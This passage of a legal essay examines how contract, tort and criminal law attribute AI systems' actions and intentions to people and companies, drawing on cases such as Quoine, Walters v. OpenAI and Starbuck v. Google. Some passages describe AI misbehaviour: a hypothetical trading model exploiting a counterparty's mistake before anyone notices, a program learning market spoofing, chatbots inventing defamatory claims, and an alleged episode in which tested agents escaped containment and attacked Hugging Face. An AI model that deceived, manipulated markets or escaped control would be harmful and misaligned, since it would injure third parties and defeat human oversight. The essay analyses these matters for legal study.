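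Under Article 8, the other side cannot rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. If a hotel's booking system offered a $400 suite for $4, the hotel could probably refuse to honour the booking, since any guest should realise that the price was a mistake. If the system offered the suite for $320, the guest would reasonably assume that there was a sale, and the hotel would have to honour the booking. This resembles the exception in *Lucy v. Zehmer* for a buyer who knows that the seller is joking. Article 8 is optional, partly because some thought that it might interfere with countries' existing rules on mistake.

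### Why an electronic agent is not an agent

The law of agency has rules for people who make contracts on behalf of others, but in the United States it does not cover software, because agency is a relationship between persons. Section 1.04(5) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. The Restatement's comments treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A legislature could change this by giving AI systems legal personality.

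If the law treats a program as an instrument, the rules on authority do not apply to it. A human agent binds her principal only if the principal authorised what she did or led the other side to believe that he had. If an assistant sent to buy printer paper signs a lease on a warehouse, her employer can usually ignore the lease. If purchasing software did the same, the employer could argue that he never used it "for that purpose", but UNCITRAL's guide attributes an action to whoever has the strongest link to it, and nobody else would have much of a link. The employer would then need Article 8 or the law of mistake to get out of the lease, so he may take a greater risk by using software than by sending a person.

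A program also owes its user no duty of loyalty, because it has no duties to anyone. A human agent must act for her principal's benefit and can't take a secret commission from a seller. If an AI shopping agent steers its user towards shops that pay its developer 8% of each sale, the user has to base any claim against the developer on their contract or on consumer law. A court might decide that the developer was the user's agent and owed her loyalty, but the developer will probably deny this in its terms.

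Finally, a human agent can be personally liable. If she claims authority she doesn't have, the other party can generally sue her for the loss, and she is also liable for any fraud or negligence she commits. An AI agent cannot pay damages, so an injured party needs a claim against the AI's user or supplier.

Air Canada tried to take advantage of this gap. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of getting their tickets. In fact the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page on its website stated. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal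 entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The ruling binds no other court, but the airline's argument was weak anyway, because the airline would normally have been liable if a human employee had given the same wrong answer.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, agency law may help the plaintiff reach a defendant that can pay. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that, he alleges, used Workday's software to screen applicants. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday was not the prospective employer, but the federal discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed this theory to proceed. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that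 employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose tools rejected some candidates and recommended others. The agent on this theory is Workday, not its software. Lin was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, so she assumed the allegations were true.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The law of mistake often depends on what the other party knew. The problem in *Quoine* was that when two programs make a contract in a fraction of a second, neither party may know about it.

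Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other people could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program to match, so the program stopped placing orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the number of offers fell. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the few offers left, that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them, at the best price available, to repay their loans.

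The best price available came from B2C2, another market-maker. Its software normally calculated prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the program could keep running if there were too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term of the exchange that made completed orders irreversible.

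Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. Chief Justice Menon, writing for four of the five judges, began with the fact that both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Such a program does only what its programmer wrote it to do, so the court had to examine what the programmer knew. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract, because otherwise a trader who discovered a mistake after writing his program could leave it running to profit from the mistake.

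Menon therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of this. Menon decided that he had not. Boonen knew that the price might reach the market, but he thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. The trial judge had found the programming opportunistic but not sinister. The morning after the trades, Boonen e-mailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Menon held that the e-mail was irrelevant because it showed only what Boonen thought after the contracts were made.

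The majority also doubted that the buyers had made the required kind of mistake, one about a term of the contract. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the court rejected its separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. Neither side could have known of the mistake when it occurred, so he asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades as they happened. Boonen's e-mail is good evidence of what it would have thought, and Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He also thought equity, the branch of law that lets judges relieve unfair results, could intervene when a party tried to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it.

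Menon had rejected a similar argument from Quoine, that the court should imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange. He called this wholly artificial, because they had chosen to let programs deal for them without a last look at the terms. His point is reasonable for traders who want certainty, but it also means that a trader can be better off using a program than a human dealer. A human dealer who saw someone paying 250 times the market price would have known at once that something was wrong, and the buyers could at least have used his knowledge against him.

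Article 8 of the Model Law might have led to a different result. The buyers could not reasonably have expected to pay such a price. Whether B2C2 ought to have known this depends on how a court imagines a reasonable person in B2C2's situation. Someone watching the trades ought to have known, but the answer is much less clear for someone who had left everything to the software, as Boonen had.

### When nobody programmed the price

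Menon's reasoning works because Boonen chose the number 10. Suppose B2C2 had used a trained AI model that responded to the shortage of offers by asking for 10 bitcoin. No programmer would have chosen that price. The developers would have set up the training, perhaps at another company that had never heard of Quoine, and B2C2's staff might only have told the model to trade profitably. It would make little sense to ask what the developers knew about the market for ether.

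The court limited its rule to deterministic programs, which is probably the wrong dividing line. An operator can make a language model give the same answer to the same question nearly every time by turning off the random choice of words. The model would then come close to meeting the court's definition, but its developers still couldn't tell from its code what prices it would offer, the way Boonen could with his program.

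A court could still apply part of the test by looking at what the user told the model to do and what the user learned before the contract. If B2C2's records showed that its model made most of its money from other traders' errors, and its managers kept the model running for that reason, those managers would probably know enough to meet the test. UNCITRAL considered a similar general rule, under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use could reveal the user's state of mind, but left the matter to judges because legal requirements and situations vary so much.

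A more serious problem arises if the model detects the mistake. Boonen's program couldn't, but a capable model might write in its log that a bid was obviously an error and that it should sell before anyone noticed. If a human dealer thought this, the law of agency would generally treat B2C2 as knowing it too. A program is not an agent, so on a strict view this rule does not apply, and B2C2 could keep the profit because no person knew of the mistake.

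Courts could solve this by attributing to the user what the model detected as well as what it did. They would not have to decide whether a model knows anything, since the aim would be to stop its user from profiting unfairly. Mance's question is simpler, because a court can answer it without examining the model. His question is artificial, as Menon said of Quoine's version, but when nobody programmed the price, asking what the programmer had in mind is just as artificial. Mance's dissent seems to offer the better rule for trained models.

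### A three-year plan that the buyer never saw

Suppose a freelance photographer asks an AI shopping agent to find photo-editing software for at most $20 a month. It chooses a plan at $15 a month and clicks "I agree" on the software company's website. The terms, which she never sees, commit her to three years and require her to pay for the remaining months if she cancels. After two months she wants to stop, and the company demands $510.

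Under the reasoning in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, her private wish for a flexible plan is irrelevant, because the company saw an ordinary acceptance and had no reason to doubt it. Under section 14 of UETA, she can't avoid the contract by arguing that no human read the terms. The click was probably her act under section 9, because she had set the agent to work. If so, E-SIGN would protect the contract too. Section 10 doesn't help her, because she made no mistake in dealing with the company's website.

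She has a better argument that the three-year commitment never became part of the contract. *Challenging Electronic Assent*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, explains that whoever wants to enforce an online agreement must prove that it was properly formed. American courts often ask whether the website gave reasonable notice of its terms, which depends on things like the size and position of a link. These tests are meant for human readers, but an AI agent may process all the text on a page, reading tiny grey print as easily as a headline. If notice to the agent always counted as notice to the photographer, companies could bury their terms in fine print, but if it never counted, they could hardly enforce any terms against people who shop through AI agents. A court could avoid both results by asking whether a reasonable person looking at the page would have noticed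 the commitment.

In Virginia, UCITA would probably apply because she was buying software. A court could give her relief if the click resulted from an electronic mistake. That is plausible if the agent misread the three-year term as a free trial, but much less so if it took the term into account and still rated the plan as the best value. She would need the agent's logs to find out which happened.

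The UN Convention could matter only if the company were in another country, and it would only stop a court from objecting to the lack of human review. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the click would be attributed to her. To rely on Article 8, she would have to show that she could not reasonably have expected the agent to accept a three-year commitment, and that the company ought to have known that she did not expect it. The company would reply that many customers knowingly accept a long commitment for a lower price. She would also lose under *Quoine* for that reason, because people do not accept such offers only by mistake.

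Her case would be much stronger if the company had hidden text on the page telling AI agents that customers could cancel at any time. The company would then have set out to cause the mistake, and she could probably win under both Article 8 and *Quoine*.

If she had sent a human assistant, the company would have had to show that he had authority. An instruction to spend up to $20 a month may not cover a three-year commitment, and nothing she told the company suggested that it did. She might also have had a claim against the assistant for exceeding his instructions. With an AI agent, any such claim would have to be against its developer.

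### The drafts of 2026

Parties can settle some of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes clauses for the European Law Institute, a law reform body, in a joint project with UNCITRAL. The draft of 28 May is not yet the Institute's official position. The clauses are for businesses, which would include the photographer, and an online marketplace could put them in its terms for buyers and sellers.

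Under the draft, a party normally bears the legal effects of what its automated system does. There are four options for unexpected outcomes:

- Option A releases the user automatically.
- Option B lets the user object promptly and ask the other side to review what happened, but the other side can refuse to release it.
- Option C requires prompt notice from the user, who can reject the outcome or choose to accept it.
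- Option D releases the user only if it gives prompt notice, and otherwise the outcome stands.

Options C and D could give the user an unfair advantage. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent bought far too much copper, the manufacturer could wait a few hours, then keep the copper if the price had risen and reject the deal if it had fallen. The requirement of prompt notice limits this, but commodity prices can change significantly within a few hours.

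Much depends on what "unexpected" means, which the drafters call one of the most challenging aspects of automated contracting, and they offer three definitions. An outcome could be unexpected because it falls outside the limits in the contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from settings that the user chose in line with the contract. The last definition would not help the photographer, because she set only a price limit and a plan at $15 a month is within it. If she had also told the agent to accept only monthly plans, and the marketplace's terms allowed her to set that limit, she could walk away under option A.

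In a note of 15 May, the UNCITRAL secretariat (2026) outlined a plan to combine UNCITRAL's six texts on electronic commerce into one. It suggested that the attribution rule in Article 7 could also become the default for messages that automated systems send outside contracts. A false customs declaration sent by an importer's software, for example, could then count as the importer's own.

There are good reasons to hold users responsible, since they chose the system and benefit from it, and the other side usually doesn't know who built it. The argument is much stronger for B2C2, which designed its own software, than for the photographer, who can't inspect or retrain the model. Article 7 doesn't give her a claim against the developer, though it doesn't rule one out. The Institute's 2025 rules on digital assistants for consumers also cover the contract between the consumer and the assistant's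 supplier. The photographer would need rules like those if the software company had paid the developer to recommend the three-year plan.

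## The view that law should judge AI by outside standards and not look for a mind

Holding users responsible for their software works fairly well for contracts, because contract law seldom depends on what anybody privately intended. But fraud, libel against politicians and most serious crimes do depend on what someone knew or intended. If an AI system makes a false statement, the people who built it may not have known about it, and a court may be unable to find out whether the system knew anything. Some lawyers conclude that in such cases courts should stop looking for a state of mind and ask whether somebody took enough care.

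### Why opaque systems defeat tests of intent

Yavar Bathaee (2018) argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that legal tests of intent and causation can fail when applied to neural networks because the networks are opaque. Engineers can inspect every number in a network and still be unable to explain why it produced a particular result or predict what it will do next. Tests of intent look for the reasons behind an act, and tests of causation often ask whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

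Suppose a fund trains a trading program only to make money. The program learns to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, which makes other traders think demand is rising. American law calls this spoofing, and it is illegal only if the trader already intends to cancel the order when placing it. Nobody at the fund intended that, and the program's settings don't reveal an intention. A negligence claim might fail too, if the fund could not have foreseen the trick.

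Bathaee proposed a sliding scale under which the ordinary tests would apply when a person closely supervises a system or can see how it works, and a plaintiff would have to prove less as supervision and transparency decline. He rejected strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm however careful it was, because he feared it would stifle innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

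One clear advantage of the sliding scale is that a firm gains nothing by knowing less about its own program. But the most capable AI systems are all fairly opaque, and people use AI agents because they don't have to supervise them. Most of the important cases would therefore fall near one end of the scale, where the rule might not differ much from the strict liability that Bathaee wanted to avoid.

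### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that requires intention could give immunity to anyone who uses one. They compare the programs to agents that act for people and create risks for others. They think the people who design, train, deploy or host a program should be responsible for those risks, and that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

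The law could judge AI by outside standards in two ways. It could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could ignore intention and hold the people behind the program to a standard of conduct. The standard would usually be reasonable care, but a company whose software manages clients' savings would owe the highest care, as a human trustee does, and strict liability would apply wherever it already applies to people.

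Ayres and Balkin think the best case for subjective tests is that they protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state cannot convict someone of making threats unless he had some awareness that others could take his words that way. Justice Kagan reasoned that people who are unsure where the line falls will censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

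This is right about programs, but the companies that run them pay the damages. A company liable for every careless falsehood about a senator could train its chatbot to refuse all questions about senators' finances, and its users would lose true answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect a malicious human speaker merely because someone wants to listen. That is true, but the law does protect people who make careless false statements about public figures, partly so that the public hears more of the truth. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's readers.

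The presumption of intent also goes further than the authority Ayres and Balkin cite for it, the American Law Institute's version of the substantial-certainty rule, which decided the case of Brian Dailey and the lawn chair. Many harms are foreseeable without being nearly certain, and a presumption that covers all of them is closer to *DPP v Smith*, the murder decision whose effect Parliament reversed. The presumption is easier to defend in a claim for compensation, where nobody goes to prison.

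### Libel by chatbot

Libel law has the clearest example of a mental test that can block a claim about AI. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", which concerns what the defendant knew rather than spite. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that this requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably circulating false information.

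Mark Walters is a radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. The summary included the false claim that the foundation was accusing Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. When a language model makes up a fact, the error is called a hallucination. Walters sued OpenAI, and Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled against him in May 2025 without a trial.

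Nobody at OpenAI had written or checked the sentence about Walters, so it was very hard to argue that anyone there knew it was false. Ayres and Balkin, who discuss his lawsuit, think it makes no sense to ask whether the model itself acted with malice. On a strict reading of the malice test, a company that publishes millions of sentences a day without reading them is harder to hold liable than a newspaper that reads what it prints.

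However, the mental test was only one reason Walters lost. Cason also found that he had not shown negligence, the standard Ayres and Balkin would use instead, or any damage to himself. And she held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have taken the summary as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) describes. So the case is weak evidence that an outside standard would have helped Walters.

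The Walters ruling shows how much depends on what counts as reasonable care. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that Judge Cason refused to hold a developer liable merely because its model hallucinates. AEI (2025), an American think tank, approves of the ruling because it rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors. Ayres and Balkin would give the warnings less weight, since a warning does not excuse a careless design. They want developers to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test their models and keep updating them. Under their approach, the best argument for a plaintiff in Walters's position would be that a filter could have caught the accusation at a modest cost.

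Complaining to the company may help a plaintiff show actual malice. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained again in 2024 and twice in the summer of 2025. He alleges that Google's AI then produced 22 more falsehoods about him in about two months, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal conviction. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, and rejected Google's argument that Starbuck had not alleged enough facts to support actual malice.

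Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and decide only whether he could possibly succeed. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Eugene Volokh and Bambauer, describes Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive. Starbuck's complaints to Google make his case stronger than Walters's, because a newspaper that repeated a story after learning it was false would face a serious risk of liability. But Google can't withdraw a chatbot's next answer the way a newspaper withdraws an article. Google may have known that its AI was unreliable about Starbuck without knowing that the AI would invent a particular conviction.

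Starbuck also uses the chatbot's own statements as evidence. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that these admissions were unreliable, since the rest of his complaint is about the chatbot making things up. According to Claims Journal (2026), Adams thought it premature to discount the claim of engineered bias. The admissions are still poor evidence of what anyone at Google wanted, because a language model can easily produce a confession that fits the question. E-mails between the engineers would be far more useful.

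A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may test the outside standard better than Walters's did. The company sued Google in March 2025 after an AI-generated summary in Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers then cancelled contracts and that the company wants more than $100 million. A federal court returned the case to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. If the judge treats Wolf River as a private party and not a public figure, it will normally have to prove only negligence. The company also says it has suffered real losses, which Walters could not show.

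### Design and foreseeability

Plaintiffs in product liability cases can often avoid questions about states of mind. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, along with Google. She argued that the app had design defects, such as a lack of proper age checks, and that the company should have foreseen the danger to children. These claims did not require her to prove that a chatbot, or anyone at the company, wanted to hurt her son.

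In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also accepted that releasing it to the public had created a foreseeable risk. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death. Gervais and Nay propose letting courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They discuss wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider as a use for this proposal, though Garcia's case reached a settlement without it.

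California takes a similar approach in its lawsuit against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, blames the attack on OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

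California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to prove why hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, or whether they had reasons at all. The state does say a good deal about what people at OpenAI knew. It alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards during testing and misled the public about its precautions, so the case still raises questions about mental states, but those of OpenAI's staff rather than the agents.

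Foreseeability may be harder to prove than Bonta suggests. Pinchas Huberman, a legal scholar, argues that when a learning machine causes harm, nobody may be able to trace the harm to wrongful conduct by its designers, makers or users. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how specific the prediction has to be, and courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted that its agents would choose Hugging Face, or how they would get in, but it could much more easily have predicted that agents with hacking skills, no safeguards and a test environment that didn't fully contain them would attack somebody.

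California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected the attack if they happened before it, but much weaker evidence if they happened afterwards. The state does allege that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. This reply could weaken OpenAI's defence, because a danger that the whole industry recognises is easier to foresee.

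### What Florida would have to prove

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began a criminal investigation of OpenAI over whether ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming its downplaying safety issues* (2026). He later brought a separate civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Outside standards may be enough to decide those three counts.

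A criminal case would be much harder. ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to make their case against the company or the people who run it. Just Security's account of American law suggests that to convict OpenAI of helping the gunman, they would have to show that the company meant to assist the crime and wanted it to succeed. Knowing that some customers are dangerous is not enough. OpenAI sells much the same service to everybody, so it looks more like FedEx than Backpage, whose staff tailored their help to the people breaking the law.

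Prosecutors could instead argue that OpenAI's decision-makers were reckless, but Just Security describes several cases that show how difficult this is to prove. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber or its engineers and instead charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device.

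Marjorie Knoller, by contrast, was convicted after her two large dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, which had been out of control or threatened someone in about 30 incidents. Nobody had to decide what the dogs intended. Florida would need evidence of warnings about as specific as those Knoller received, perhaps a record showing that an employee had recognised the gunman's plans in his chats and that managers had decided to do nothing. It would also have to show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to the attack.

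The Florida investigation shows a weakness in Ayres and Balkin's proposal. They write that where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, it should require reasonableness from those who design and run AI programs. In a criminal court, that could mean convicting an engineer for carelessness. By their own account, subjective tests protect human liberty, and the engineer's liberty would be at stake even if the program has none. The proposal is much more convincing when the penalty is money, as in their detailed examples of libel and copyright.

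### Wrongs that depend on purpose

Some conduct is wrong only because of its purpose. A seller who tells a buyer that the roof is sound has committed fraud if he knows that it leaks, but not if he has made an honest mistake. If courts never considered purpose, it is unclear what would still count as fraud.

One reply is to redefine the legal wrong so that it no longer requires a mental element. Ayres and Balkin cite a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, which would do this for violations of securities law involving AI. People would be strictly liable for such violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. This could change the outcome in the Law Commission's example of an AI system that lies to investors. Under the present offence, the company might escape liability because no employee knew about the lies. Under a rule like the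 senators', the company would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps, such as checking a sample of the messages. Because it had not, it would be liable for failing to prevent the lies, which is a lesser accusation than fraud but much easier to prove.

This works less well for spoofing, because the same outward conduct is often innocent. Honest traders who quote prices all day know in advance that they will cancel most of their orders. A presumption that a program intends whatever is foreseeable would treat them all as spoofers. A regulator would have to describe the suspicious pattern instead, such as large orders that always disappear just after a small trade in the other direction. That is an outside standard, but a regulator could write it only by first understanding the purpose of spoofing.

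Another problem is that strict liability would treat deliberate and careless discrimination alike. Suppose two companies use hiring programs that reject women over 50 twice as often as other applicants. One program learned this pattern from old records, while a manager at the other company chose the records to get that result. American employment law already lets applicants challenge practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, whatever the employer intended, if the employer can't justify them. Both companies could therefore lose, but the manager did something much worse than the company that failed to check its data.

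The law should probably use outside standards to decide who pays and mental tests to decide who deserves a heavier penalty. Copyright already works roughly like this. A company can infringe without meaning to, but maximum statutory damages rise to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Ayres and Balkin say that a language model cannot infringe wilfully. But the manager who chose the biased records could discriminate deliberately, and a court can look for evidence of his intent in his e-mails without any theory of machine minds.

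That answer leaves out cases in which no person had a bad purpose but the machine behaved as if it had one. A sales chatbot might misstate prices because its data are out of date, or because its training rewarded false statements that increased sales. The customer loses the same amount either way, and the company may be equally surprised. But better data would fix the problem only in the first case, so even a regulator unconcerned with blame would want to know the cause.

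### Compared with what?

The result of a reasonable-care test depends on what the AI is compared with. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in 50,000 answers, a careful pharmacist does so once in 10,000, and the best rival chatbot does so once in 200,000. The pharmacy's chatbot is better than a reasonable pharmacist but worse than a reasonable chatbot, if that means the best one available. Its mistakes may also be stranger than a pharmacist's. If it recommended a hundred times the proper dose, its good average would not lessen the harm to the patient who received it.

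Ayres and Balkin avoid part of this problem by judging the developers' care rather than the machine's skill. They think a language model should be compared with a defectively designed product, not with a journalist, because a model doesn't research a story before publishing it. American courts usually judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and the natural comparison is with a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. For the pharmacy, a court would ask whether its supplier could have added a dosage check, and at what price.

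That seems the most workable version of a "reasonable AI" standard, but Goldman warns that references to industry standards raise costly factual questions about what the industry is and what its standards are. The answers will also change whenever a better model comes out. A developer also can't always defend itself by pointing to its competitors. In 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did not use them. OpenAI's point about every major AI lab may run into the same difficulty.

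Strict liability makes the comparison unnecessary, since the pharmacy or its supplier would pay for the dangerous dose however good the chatbot was. That is attractive when the victim did nothing wrong and the company can insure itself, but it also discourages useful products. If the chatbot replaced pharmacists and made a fifth as many dangerous mistakes, its owner could still owe a lot for those mistakes, while a pharmacist who had taken reasonable care would owe nothing. Ayres and Balkin would therefore use strict liability only where it already applies to people.

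All these standards need a defendant, but an AI agent may have nobody behind it whom the law can find. Someone could start an agent from an anonymous account, pay for its servers in cryptocurrency and then disappear, leaving it to trade or publish by itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems, but tracing helps only if there is somebody to find. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace.

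## Corporations as the precedent for intent without a mind

A company has no mind, but courts regularly convict companies of fraud, bribery and other crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay cite this as proof that criminal law already departs a long way from individual minds, and think it could do the same for AI. Whether the precedent helps depends on how courts find a company's intent, which they have mostly done by finding a person who had the intent and treating it as the company's.

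### Borrowing a person's intent

American federal courts can attribute the intent of almost any employee to a corporation, provided the employee acted within his authority and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), railway managers had illegally refunded part of the freight charges on shipments of sugar. The Supreme Court held the company responsible for "the knowledge and purposes" of its agents, as quoted in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*.

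The rule can be too harsh, because one dishonest clerk can make a company guilty of a crime it took every reasonable step to prevent. It can also be too lenient, because a company escapes liability if no single employee had the whole guilty state of mind. Diamantis (2016) argues in *Corporate Criminal Minds* that the rule's results conflict with every major theory of what criminal law is for.

English courts traditionally identified a company only with its "directing mind and will", usually the board and a few top executives. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the reduced packets had run out. An assistant put out full-price packets, and the shop manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person, because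 he was too junior to count as Tesco.

This rule, the identification doctrine, works for a corner shop whose owner cheats the customers himself, but in a bank the cheating may happen many levels below the board. Prosecutors investigating the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, charged individual Barclays employees but concluded that they could not prosecute the bank. The people involved were "middle and senior-ranking", according to the Law Commission's summary, but none sat on the board.

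The Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand, loosened the doctrine in *Meridian* (1995). Investment managers at Meridian had secretly used money under its control to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. Anyone who knew that they held such a stake had to disclose it, but Meridian's board knew nothing. Lord Hoffmann held that the disclosure rule was meant to treat the knowledge of whoever bought the stake for the company as the company's own, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by keeping its directors ignorant. The weakness of this approach is that nobody can be sure whose mind counts under a particular statute until a court has interpreted it.

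Parliament chose a more general solution in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If a senior manager commits an economic crime such as fraud while acting within his actual or apparent authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, so the head of a large division would probably qualify. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed extending the rule to all offences. The rule might have covered some of the more senior people in the Barclays case, but prosecutors must still prove that a senior manager committed the offence.

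### Adding up what employees know

A company could try to defeat all these rules by dividing the work so that nobody knows enough to be guilty. American courts responded with the collective knowledge doctrine. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, as the law required. A customer had made each withdrawal by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The appeals court approved the judge's instruction to the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

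Combining employees' mental states and attributing the result to the company works much better for knowledge than for intent. If one employee knows that a drum contains acid and another knows that its contents will go into the river, it makes some sense to say the company knows that acid will go into the river. But if neither employee wants to poison the river, combining their wishes does not produce a wish to poison it.

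Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code of 1995 allows prosecutors to prove a company's guilty state of mind by showing that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaking the law. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices in the whole company or the relevant part of it.

Bant reports in *Catching the corporate conscience* that the provision has greatly influenced how Australian companies try to prevent misconduct, but has largely failed as a way of holding them liable afterwards. It is unclear what evidence proves a culture, and it is hard to infer a specific state of mind from one. If everyone in a sales department laughs at the compliance training, the department may well have a bad culture, but that doesn't show the company knew a particular advertisement was false.

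### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, wants courts to find a company's state of mind in the way it operates. Companies have no natural memory and their staff keep changing, so they depend on procedures, policies and established practices. Such a system exists to produce some result, which a court can work out by examining the system. Bant calls her theory systems intentionality.

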